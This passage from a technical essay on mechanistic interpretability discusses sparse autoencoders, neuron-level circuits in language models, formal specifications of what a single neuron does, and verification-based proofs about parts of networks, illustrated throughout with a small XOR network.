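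The SAE in this example can fail when features occur together. Features 1 and 2 together give activations of (2,1) and latents of 1, 2 and 0, so the reconstruction is (3,2). Features 1 and 3 together give activations of (1,1), which the SAE reconstructs exactly using only the latent for feature 2, even though feature 2 is absent. Reconstruction error is therefore a sign of a problem, but a perfect reconstruction doesn't prove that the features are right.

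Real SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports results for SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. With 768 latents, replacing the true activations with the SAE's reconstruction avoided 91.5% of the damage that zero ablation causes, or 87.6% of the damage from mean ablation. With 1,536 latents, the figures were 94.2% and 91.5%. A proof about the latents applies to the network with the SAE inserted. Transferring it to the original network requires a bound on the error, which a later section discusses.

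The units also depend on how many latents the researcher chooses. Leask and colleagues cite an example in which a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, splits into three in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. They ask whether any size of SAE finds canonical units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller meaningful parts).

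One test of whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is complete is to add latents to it from a larger SAE. If the reconstruction improves, the added latent carries information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, which is now included twice. The angle between a latent's direction and that of its nearest counterpart in the smaller SAE roughly predicted which would happen. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE had no close counterpart in a 768-latent SAE, including one that responded to "make sure".

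One study tested whether latents are atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the latent directions of another. This meta-SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

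The sparsity penalty can produce such compounds. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to encode them, with two active for a blue square. But nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active latent per picture, so a large SAE may learn a "blue square" latent even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

The evidence against completeness seems stronger than the evidence on atomicity. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions it decomposed, and it is itself an SAE whose size someone had to choose. Splitting the Einstein direction into parts also doesn't show that the network builds it from those parts. Leask and colleagues studied two language models and no very large SAEs, and they remain uncertain whether canonical units exist. *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*,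 a 2025 paper cited in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), gives another reason to doubt uniqueness.

The effect of any direction, like that of a neuron, also depends on context. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that scaling activations in a nonlinear network can switch later neurons on or off, so a direction alone doesn't determine its effect.

### Circuits made of neurons

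Many researchers turned to SAEs because neuron circuits seemed too large to be useful. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that earlier comparisons used the wrong coordinates. Those comparisons used the output of a feed-forward layer, whose coordinates are not privileged because no nonlinearity acts on each one separately. The new study instead used the activations a.

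Its main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads an opening such as "The secretaries near the cars" and should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers scored each neuron on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in the number of the subject, kept the neurons with the highest scores, and tested them on 40 further pairs while mean-ablating the rest. In simplified form, a neuron's score is

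$$\text{score}(a) = \Delta a \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

where m is the gap between the two verbs' logits, Δa is the difference between the neuron's activations on the two sentences, and the last factor is the change in m per unit of activation.

The symmetries described above don't change this score. For h1 in the XOR network, moving from (0,1) to (1,1) changes the activation by 1 and the effect per unit is −2, so the score is −2. After rescaling by 3, the activation changes by 3 and the effect per unit is −2/3, so the score is still −2. Flipping the signs of a gated neuron's w_in and w_out doesn't change the score either.

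A change of basis keeps the total of the scores but can divide it differently among the coordinates. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with effects per unit of 2 and 0, and only the first changes between two inputs, by 1. Multiplying each change by its effect gives scores of 2 and 0. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, both new coordinates change by about 0.71 and have an effect of about 1.41 per unit, so the scores are 1 and 1. The total is still 2, but we now need two coordinates to account for it. In a layer with thousands of coordinates, the wrong basis can spread a small circuit over many of them.

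With a scoring method called Integrated Gradients, which averages the effect per unit at several points between the two activations, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of layer-output coordinates that performed equally well. The neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

A second method, RelP, closed that gap. It treats some parts of the calculation as constants, including attention weights and the scale of the stream, so that a single backward pass gives every score. It also halves the credit that passes through a gated neuron's product, because otherwise each of the two factors would receive credit for the whole product and the total would double. These simplifications affect only the choice of neurons, because the researchers tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

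With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, the two measures from the previous section. A neuron that appears in the circuit at two positions in the sentence is counted twice. Neuron circuits were also much smaller than layer-output circuits in two Gemma 2 models. The Llama result held when the method used single sentences instead of matched pairs.

The researchers then gave the instruction-tuned version of the model 50 questions that require an intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

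Multiplying a group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role, for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions. This supports the idea that a neuron can have a recognisable role more strongly than the grammar result does, because the answer changed as predicted.

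The researchers selected the 23 neurons by hand and chose the steering strength for each group in the Dallas example. They also excluded 12 neurons that were active on every task and at many positions, because they seemed to carry nothing task-specific. But a constant contribution can still be necessary, as with the table leg in an earlier section. The full circuits also remain hard to read. On the grammar task, reaching 80% faithfulness by selecting connections took about 100,000 of them.

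These results support using neurons as units of causal analysis. Neurons are parts of the network itself, so using them introduces no reconstruction error, and a small set of them can account for a behaviour. But the scores measure how much a neuron matters to one task, and a neuron can score highly without having a single meaning. In the grammar circuit, neuron 12056 in layer 19 activates negatively on English plural subjects, while its positive activations seem to occur on Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "to be able to".

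The neurons involved in addition show that a neuron's label can differ greatly from its role. The researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For neuron 10677 in layer 21, a sum ending in 1 has a higher score than a sum with another last digit in 99.9% of pairs. Yet the automatic description of the neuron's negative activations is about the word "and" before lists. As a check, the researchers also looked for neurons that track remainders on division by 3, which are of little use for adding in base 10. None did much better than chance.

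Another neuron had an equally specific role for sums ending in 7, and its description mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in text about US presidents. Both years end in 7, so one role may explain both the sums and the history. The neuron whose description mentions "and" has no apparent common role of this kind. It may have one that nobody has noticed, or its function may vary with the task, like that of Cummins's assembly-line worker.

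## Specifications that could be written for one neuron

Neuron 10677 has a label about the word "and", and it plays a role in sums ending in 1, but neither description is exact enough to prove. An exact claim about a neuron can take at least five forms. These forms differ in what someone has to supply besides the network's weights, and in whether only one claim of that form is true.

The XOR network is small enough to test all five. Its inputs x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, its neurons are h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2), and its output is y = h2 − 2·h1.

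### Arithmetic, inputs and effects

The least ambitious claim is the neuron's arithmetic:

$$\text{for all } x:\quad a(x) = \varphi(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b)$$

The weights determine the neuron's formula, so using it as the specification requires no outside information. The formula is also unique, apart from the changes of scale and sign described in the previous section. But the neuron satisfies this specification by definition.

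An input condition is more informative:

$$\text{for all } x \in D:\quad a(x) > \theta \iff C(x)$$

Someone has to choose the inputs D, the threshold θ and the concept C. If D is the four input pairs, θ is 0 and C is "both inputs are 1", the four cases in the first section's table prove that h1 activates exactly when C holds. D and θ determine which inputs activate the neuron, but many descriptions fit those inputs. For h1, "the inputs add up to 2" is as accurate as "both inputs are 1".

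An effect condition describes what happens when we raise the activation, here by 1:

$$\text{for all } x \in D:\quad \big|\,y(x \mid \text{do}(a = a(x) + 1)) - y(x)\,\big| \ge \delta$$

Raising h1 by 1 lowers y by 2 on every input, so the condition holds for any δ up to 2. The largest valid δ is unique once someone has chosen D, the size of the increase, and the output to measure. The choice of output matters. If a later component checks only whether y exceeds 0.5, raising h1 by 1 changes the result of that check on (0,1) and (1,0) but not on the other two inputs.

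We can also combine a trigger with an effect:

$$\text{for all } x \in D:\quad a(x) > \theta \iff C(x), \quad \text{and} \quad y(x) - y(x \mid \text{do}(a = 0)) = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if } C(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For h1, the combined claim is that it subtracts 2 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise does nothing. This claim requires the same choices as an input condition, plus an output and a replacement value for the activation (here 0). These choices fix the size of the effect, but C can still be worded in more than one way. Unlike an input condition alone, the combined claim distinguishes h1 in the XOR network from the same neuron in the OR network, where it subtracts only 1.

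Philosophers have proposed similar requirements for saying that part of a system represents something. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists three: the part carries information about a property, the system uses that information, and the part could misrepresent the property. The combined claim covers the first two. The third is met because if we set h1 to 1 on the input (1,0), it signals that both inputs are 1 when they are not, and the output changes from 1 to −1. We can call this an error only because "both inputs are 1" has a meaning that doesn't depend on h1.

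### A role in an algorithm

Subtracting 2 makes sense as part of a method for computing XOR. We can state such a role exactly using causal abstraction, which compares the network with a simpler algorithm and requires the two to respond the same way when we intervene on matching parts.

The usual test is an interchange intervention, which replaces an activation with its value on another input, as Huang and colleagues did with sentences about years. We run the network on a base input b, but give the neuron its value from a source input s. We do the same with a variable v in the algorithm, and compare the results. The neuron plays the role of v if

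$$\text{for all } b, s \in D:\quad \tau\big(y(b \mid \text{do}(a = a(s)))\big) = A\big(b \mid \text{do}(v = v(s))\big)$$

where A is the algorithm's output and τ translates the network's output into the algorithm's terms.

With the source (1,1) and the base (1,0), the neuron h1 receives the value 1, h2 keeps its value of 1, and the output is 1 − 2 = −1. The algorithm "sum minus twice AND", with h1 in the role of AND, also gives −1, because the base inputs sum to 1 and the AND of the source inputs is 1.

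A second algorithm, "OR and not AND", uses only true and false. For the same pair, OR and AND are both true, so the answer is false. This matches the network's output if we count values above 0.5 as true.

Since h1 is either 0 or 1, the 16 pairs of inputs reduce to eight different cases.

| Base input | h1 from the source | Network output y | Sum minus twice AND | Is y above 0.5? | OR and not AND |
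|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | False |
| (0,0) | 1 | −2 | −2 | No | False |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes | True |
| (0,1) | 1 | −1 | −1 | No | False |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes | True |
| (1,0) | 1 | −1 | −1 | No | False |
| (1,1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | Yes | True |
| (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | No | False |

Both algorithms pass every test, so h1 has two provable roles. The roles are compatible, because "OR and not AND" is a coarser version of "sum minus twice AND" that ignores the difference between a sum of 1 and a sum of 2. If we also fix how to read the output, the table determines all eight answers for any algorithm that passes with h1 as AND, though the algorithm may reach them by different steps.

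Specifying a neuron's role requires more outside choices than the other claims do, because someone has to propose the algorithm, decide which variable the neuron stands for, and choose how to read activations and outputs. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also points out that two models can agree exactly under corresponding interventions even when it is unclear where the low-level model represents each variable. Constructive abstraction, which is stricter than requiring this agreement alone, therefore gives each variable its own non-overlapping set of neurons.

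That set may need more than one neuron. Geiger and colleagues describe a hand-built network that takes two pairs of inputs and checks whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain equal inputs or both contain unequal ones. To compare the inputs in the first pair, its first layer uses the neurons

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

These two inputs are equal exactly when the two activations are equal. Each neuron detects when one particular input is the larger, while the variable "same" belongs to both neurons together. The rule against overlap also excludes the earlier code in which two neurons stored three features, because each feature would need its own set of neurons.

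### Allowing exceptions

A trained network will rarely satisfy a claim about every input. Each claim has a weaker version that only needs to hold with probability at least 1 − ε for an input drawn at random from a distribution.

| Claim | What must hold with probability at least 1 − ε |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A simpler formula gives a value within a set distance of a(x) |
| Input condition | "a(x) exceeds θ" and "C(x) is true" are both right or both wrong |
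| Effect condition | Raising the activation by 1 changes y by at least δ |
| Both together | The trigger and the effect are both as described on the same input |
| Role in an algorithm | Network and algorithm agree after an interchange, for random b and s |

Someone now also has to supply the distribution and ε, and the specification may no longer be unique, because claims that differ on only a few inputs can all pass. If the four XOR inputs are equally likely, "h1 is never active" is right 75% of the time. If (1,1) made up only 1% of inputs, the same claim would pass at ε = 0.01, even though it misses the only input that activates h1.

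Errors also add up. If the trigger fails on at most 5% of inputs and the effect fails on at most 5%, we can only be sure that both hold on at least 90%.

For a role in an algorithm, the share of pairs that agree is called interchange intervention accuracy. It too can be high for a wrong description. For example, an algorithm that computes XOR directly from the base input and gives h1 no role agrees with the network's true-or-false answer on 11 of the 16 pairs, or 69%. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), an early application of these interventions to trained language networks, therefore looks at pairs where the intervention changes the output. The algorithm that gives h1 no role fails on all five such pairs here, while "OR and not AND" passes on all five.

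Another approach is to replace part of the network with its description. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, studied a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. They require that, with probability at least 1 − ε, each component's description matches what the component computes, and swapping in the description leaves the network's answer unchanged. They set the same requirements for everything up to a given component, because small errors can accumulate from one component to the next. They estimate ε from a test set, with a confidence interval, which gives statistical evidence instead of a proof.

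If we apply the replacement test to the XOR network and replace h1 with a rule that outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, the network's output stays the same for every input. If we replace h2 with a rule that outputs 1 when at least one input is 1 and 0 otherwise, the output on (1,1) becomes −1 instead of 0. Both values are below 0.5, so describing h2 as an "or" detector is good enough for the true-or-false answer but not for the exact number.

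### How many explanations fit a small network

The two algorithms for h1 are compatible, but trained networks can have conflicting explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list and test the candidate explanations. One of these networks computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They first ran every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to the output, with the rest of the network removed. They found that 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates whose values always matched the activations. The average circuit had about 536 such readings.

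They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that could implement it. They tested only two algorithms for this network but found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. So the test could not determine which algorithm the network used or where it was.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

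These counts probably overstate the number of different mechanisms, since a circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a new circuit. But Méloux and colleagues consider most of the explanations incompatible, because they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons.

Spare capacity seems to be part of the reason a network can have several explanations. The two-neuron XOR network used here has only one perfect circuit, because removing any connection breaks it. If a neuron counts as true only when its activation is above some threshold, the network also has only one reading as logic gates, with h1 as AND and h2 as OR. A higher threshold would make h2 an AND gate too, but both neurons would then be false on both (0,0) and (0,1), which require different outputs. Without the threshold rule, a second reading fits, because counting only the value 1 as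 true makes h2 an XOR gate. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, which leaves less spare capacity, the number of explanations fell as the number of tasks rose from one to four.

### When the mapping does the work

A mapping between a network and an algorithm can be so flexible that it fits anything. Suppose a neuron computes x1 + 2·x2 on binary inputs. Its activation is 0, 1, 2 or 3, with a different value for each of the four inputs. If we can label these values true or false however we like, we can obtain all 16 possible truth tables, including AND (only 3 is true) and XOR (only 1 and 2 are true). If only values above a threshold can count as true, we can obtain only five of them.

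Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result about interchange interventions on whole layers. Many researchers allow an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates before the intervention and converts them back afterwards. With no limit on this map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under these conditions:

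- there are at most as many possible inputs as whole numbers
- different inputs always produce different activations in each layer
- every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output
- the network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm's steps

Roughly, the activations identify the input, so a complex enough map can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm. Every output is also reachable, so the map can convert a changed variable back into activations that produce the algorithm's answer. We therefore learn little from the match about how the network works.

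The proof shows only that such maps exist, but Sutter and colleagues also found some by training them. They ran Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models perfectly, although those models had learned nothing. With a linear map, its match to the 410-million-parameter model improved as the model was trained, roughly in step with the model's performance.

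This result applies less directly to a single neuron. Sutter and colleagues also tested the simplest map, which assigns sets of neurons to variables without transforming the neurons first, and it generally gave the worst match. Keeping the neurons as coordinates therefore guards against this kind of overfitting, but it may also miss variables spread over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work on a network trained to compare two pairs of inputs found no match using sets of neurons, but found one after rotating the layer's coordinates.

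### Restricting the mapping or accepting several explanations

One reply is to allow only linear maps, on the assumption that networks store concepts as directions. Sutter and colleagues think this is reasonable when there are grounds for the assumption. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance a map's simplicity against its accuracy.

Linear maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a rule that no English speaker follows, in which the verb is singular after "the man" and plural after "the woman". Suppose one neuron is −1 for men and +1 for women but has no effect on the verb. A second neuron makes the verb plural when it is positive, and it is −0.5 for both sentences. Copying either neuron's value alone from the woman's sentence into the man's leaves the verb singular. But copying the component along the diagonal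 between the two neurons raises both activations by 1, which moves the verb neuron from −0.5 to 0.5 and makes the verb plural. The intervention has combined a direction that detects gender with an unrelated direction that controls the verb.

They found such features in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. In Llama-3.1-8B, they located an apparent "carry the one" variable for adding two-digit numbers. Removing the two coordinates lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Later components can hide the effect of a removal, as an earlier section explained, but the result is still strong evidence that the model did not depend on that variable. A claim about one neuron is safer in this respect, because swapping a single activation cannot combine two directions.

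Another reply is to judge an explanation by how well it generalises. Geiger and colleagues accept that, with unrestricted maps, every suitable network implements every suitable algorithm. They regard this as a useful minimal sense of "implement", because a match lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs, and a contrived mapping is unlikely to do so. Evidence from language models supports this. When Sutter and colleagues tested their nonlinear map on names that weren't in its training data, it no longer matched well. A proof about a neuron's role could apply the same idea by fixing the mapping first and then using a set D that includes new kinds of input.

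Méloux and colleagues also consider accepting several explanations. If the purpose is to predict or control a network, any explanation that does this may be good enough. They compare this to classical mechanics, where two formulations describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

Someone who wants a single explanation could choose the simplest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, mention that two research teams published inconsistent explanations of the same model. They recommend comparing explanations by simplicity, success on new data, and how hard they are to alter without making them worse. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to choose between explanations, since one extra node is a poor reason to reject an explanation that is completely different from its rival. Simplicity also depends on the language used to write the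 explanation. For example, "both inputs are 1" is short in logic, while "the product of the inputs" is short in arithmetic.

The number of explanations matters for a proof only if we claim that there is just one. To make that stronger claim, we have to state the class of alternatives. We can sometimes prove it by ruling out every other explanation in that class, as we did for threshold readings of the two-neuron network.

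### Defining "is about war"

All the claims proved so far concern conditions with exact definitions, such as "both inputs are 1". A claim such as "this neuron activates exactly on text that is about war" needs a definition of "about war" that determines whether each text in D qualifies.

A keyword rule is exact, but it doesn't match the intended concept. A rule that checks for the word "war" accepts an article about a price war and rejects a description of soldiers in a trench that never uses the word. Adding keywords changes which passages are misclassified but doesn't eliminate the errors, because whether a passage is about war depends on its meaning as a whole.

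Human judgement comes closer to the concept. We could count a text as about war if most of 100 readers say it is after reading a set of instructions. But nobody can collect these judgements for every possible text, and a different group might vote differently on borderline cases, such as a soldier's letter home about the food. A trained classifier can label any text, but then the proof shows only that two networks agree.

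It is also hard to say when the neuron is wrong, as with the cell in the first section that responds to both snakes and garden hoses. A neuron that activates on texts about war and texts about chess could be detecting war and wrongly activating on chess, or correctly detecting "war or chess". Geiger and colleagues observe that saying something misrepresents seems to require preferring some less accurate descriptions over more accurate ones. The reason for that preference has to come from outside the weights, such as from the purpose of the system or the simplicity of the concept.

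We can avoid some of the difficulty by leaving borderline cases open. Let W⁻ be a condition that only clear cases meet, and let W⁺ be a broad condition that anything about war should meet. Then we could try to prove

$$\text{for all } x \in D:\quad W^-(x) \implies a(x) > \theta \implies W^+(x)$$

For example, W⁻ could cover sentences of the form "The army of [country] invaded [country] in [year]", and W⁺ could cover any text containing a word from a long list connected with conflict. The neuron must activate on all text in W⁻ and must not activate on any text outside W⁺. This claim is exact and could be false, but it covers much less than people mean by "about war".

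A neuron's effects are often easier to define, because a language model's output consists of scores for particular tokens. The claim "Raising this neuron's activation increases the score of 'war' relative to 'peace'" is precise without a definition of what a text is about. The claim that the neuron makes the model write about war is harder to define, because someone has to decide which of the resulting texts are about war.

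## What has been proved about parts of networks

Most published proofs about trained networks concern groups of components. The single neurons named in them are usually conditions in a rule, such as "if these neurons are on and those are off, the network outputs label 2".

### Neurons as conditions in a rule

The XOR network, whose output is y = h2 − 2·h1, has a simple rule of this kind:

$$h_1 = 0 \ \text{ and } \ h_2 > 0 \implies y > 0$$

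The proof takes one line, because y equals h2 when h1 is 0. It doesn't use x1 or x2, so someone could check it without knowing what either neuron detects. The rule also doesn't give h1 a function, because it requires h1 to be off but doesn't specify what turns it on.

Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe a tool that finds such rules in trained networks and tries to prove them. The rules have the form

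$$\text{for all } x:\quad \sigma(F_l(x)) \implies P(F(x))$$

Here F_l(x) is the list of activations in layer l, σ is a set of conditions on individual neurons (on, off, or above or below a threshold), and P is a property of the network's output F(x), such as a particular label.

Prophecy runs the network on a dataset, records the activations in a layer, and trains a decision tree to predict the output property from them. The tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each on a single neuron. Each path through the tree that ends in examples with only one outcome becomes a rule. Prophecy picks the rule that covers the most examples of a label and passes it to Marabou, a program that searches for counterexamples and can prove that none exist.

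In a network that classifies handwritten digits, Marabou took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5. The rule has twelve conditions on a layer of ten neurons, and 4,332 training images satisfied it. The proof covers only images whose pixel values and activations fall within the ranges spanned by those training images. An image outside those ranges could satisfy the rule and still get another label.

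This proof may be easier than it looks. The layer is the last one and has as many neurons as there are digits, so its activations are presumably the digit scores. The rule requires neuron 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and every other neuron except neuron 9 to be at most 1,778.3. If the activations are the scores, the rule alone implies that digit 5 outscores eight of the nine other digits.

A rule for the digit 2 is a better test, because it uses the on-off states of 15 neurons in the layer before. Marabou proved that no input in the box can get a label from 4 to 9, but it ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. The whole attempt took 20 minutes. The network correctly classified about 95% of the held-out images that satisfied the rule, so the full claim may have exceptions. When a proof fails, Prophecy shrinks the region and tries again, down to a single image if necessary. A proof for a single image is certain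 to succeed, but it shows only what running the network on that image would show.

Gopinath and colleagues also use activation patterns to split long proofs. To prove that input condition A guarantees output B, they prove that A guarantees a pattern σ in a middle layer and that σ guarantees B. This resembles the combined trigger-and-effect specification in the previous section, but it applies to a pattern over many neurons, and the trigger only has to be sufficient.

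A pattern with fewer conditions covers more inputs. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) mark each neuron in a pattern as 1 (on), 0 (off) or * (either). They start from the states that nearly all examples of a class share. They then change one entry at a time to * and keep the change if Marabou can still prove that the pattern guarantees the class. In a digit classifier with 1,024 neurons, the pattern for the digit 0 shrank from 751 fixed entries to 480. It then matched 98.78% of the test images of that digit, up from 71.51%.

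Two details weaken this result. Geng and colleagues accept a pattern even if the guarantee holds only for inputs that both match it and are close to a chosen reference image. They also keep a neuron's entry whenever Marabou takes longer than five minutes, so some of the 480 entries may be unnecessary.

Geng and colleagues call a neuron "essential" if it has a fixed state in some minimal pattern. This doesn't establish that the neuron has a function, because a network can have several minimal patterns. For the duplicate neurons h and h′ from an earlier section, "h is on" and "h′ is on" are both minimal patterns. Both neurons are therefore essential by this definition, but the network can do without either one. Geng and colleagues leave the interpretation of individual neurons to future work.

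### How a program can cover infinitely many inputs

Marabou and similar programs, called verifiers, cannot run a network on every input, so they work with ranges of values. If x1 and x2 in the XOR network can each be anything from 0 to 1, their sum lies between 0 and 2, so h1 lies between 0 and 1 and h2 between 0 and 2. From these ranges alone, y = h2 − 2·h1 could be anything from −2 to 2.

The true range of y is 0 to 1. The estimate is too wide because it allows h1 to be 1 while h2 is 0. That can never happen, since both neurons depend on the same sum. A verifier can remove the error by treating the two states of h1 separately. With s = x1 + x2,

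$$y = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } s \le 1 \ (h_1 \text{ off}) \\ 2 - s & \text{if } s > 1 \ (h_1 \text{ on}) \end{cases}$$

Both cases keep y between 0 and 1, which proves the exact range. Activation patterns are also useful in proofs because fixing the state of a ReLU neuron makes its output a linear function of its input, so the verifier doesn't have to split that neuron into two cases. If no states are fixed, n neurons can require up to 2ⁿ cases.

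Proven ranges can also limit an effect that depends on context. In an earlier example, a neuron's effect on a later gated neuron had no upper limit, because the gate value could be arbitrarily large. If a verifier proves that the gate value stays between −1 and 2 throughout a region, the effect stays between about −0.27 and 1.76 per unit of activation.

### Shorter proofs of a small transformer's accuracy

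Understanding how a network works can reduce the number of cases further. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 such models from different random seeds and checked the method on another 604 models that read lists of other lengths. Each model had one attention head and no feed-forward layer, so it contained no neurons.

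The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. Gross and colleagues used this account to write 102 proof strategies, each of which calculates a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. The table shows five of them, with bounds averaged over the 151 models.

| Strategy | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
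|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check cases with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Never consider three numbers jointly | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for related terms | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Also approximate two parts of the model more cheaply | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The second strategy uses about four million times fewer operations than the first. It relies on the fact that if one of these models is right on certain simple inputs that use at most three of the numbers in a list, it is also right on the full list. The shorter strategies bound several parts of the model separately and add up the results, so they include impossible combinations, as the range from −2 to 2 did in the XOR network. The correction in the third row avoids some of these combinations by moving the part that two terms share into one of them before bounding each.

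Gross and colleagues describe such a proof as a worst-case ablation. The proof assumes that the unexplained parts of the model take whatever values would do the most damage, rather than replacing them with zero or their mean. A loose bound can therefore indicate that an explanation leaves out something important. Consistent with this, some proofs approximate the attention scores by a single pattern that depends on the size of each number, and their bounds were tighter for models in which that pattern was more dominant.

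A bound can also be loose because it assumes that errors combine in the worst possible way. In the matrix that determines the attention scores, the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next, but the matrix is a product of several others. When Gross and colleagues approximated each factor separately and made this assumption about the leftover errors, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the resulting accuracy guarantee was trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors fail to build up.

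These theorems bound the accuracy of the whole model, and the strategy that uses no account of the attention head gives the highest guarantee. Using such an account shortens the proof, but a bound on accuracy doesn't prove that the account is the only one that fits.

Gross and colleagues left feed-forward layers to later work, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies one such layer, made of ReLU neurons. The models in the paper do addition that wraps around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock. Earlier researchers had worked out an algorithm for such a model, but not how the ReLU layer carried out its part. Others had described what the layer computes by listing every input. The paper sets out to explain how the layer computes its result and to support that explanation with a formal proof.

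According to the subtitle, the layer computes numerical integration, approximating the area under a curve by adding up many narrow strips. If each neuron supplies one strip, this result comes closer than the others here to showing that a single neuron has a function. That function would still be part of a joint calculation, since a strip is useful only when the other neurons supply the rest of the area.

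### Circuits certified over a region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a small part of an image network can stand in for the whole. Researchers usually check a circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues require it to match the full network on every input in a continuous region Z, such as all images whose pixels differ only slightly from those of given images:

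$$\text{for all } z \in Z:\quad \|f_C(z \mid \text{rest} = \alpha) - f(z)\| \le \delta$$

Here f is the full network, f_C is the circuit C, α is a fixed replacement for all activations outside the circuit (zero in the experiments), and δ is the largest allowed difference.

Their second guarantee concerns the replacement. For given images x_j, the circuit must match the network whatever values the other components take, as long as those values could arise from some input in Z:

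$$\text{for all } \alpha \in \mathcal{H}(Z):\quad \|f_C(x_j \mid \text{rest} = \alpha) - f(x_j)\| \le \delta$$

This amounts to resample ablation with every possible sample from the region. Checking either guarantee involves connecting the network to a copy in which only the circuit can respond to the input, then using a verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs.

They used small networks from verification research to compare certified circuits with circuits found by the usual sampling. The components were neurons for MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits) and whole filters for the other three datasets. The table covers the first guarantee.

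| Dataset | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Average time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 s |

Sampling took less than a second on average, but most of the circuits it found failed somewhere in the region. The certified circuits had only a few more components. But for the second guarantee on MNIST they were smaller, averaging 17.0 neurons against 20.0 for circuits found with zero ablation, only 58% of which met the guarantee.

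A certificate of this kind shows that about 16 neurons are enough to reproduce the output near certain images. It doesn't say what any of the 16 does, or even that all of them are necessary. Hadad and colleagues therefore define four degrees of minimality, and illustrate them with six components that the network combines by XOR:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

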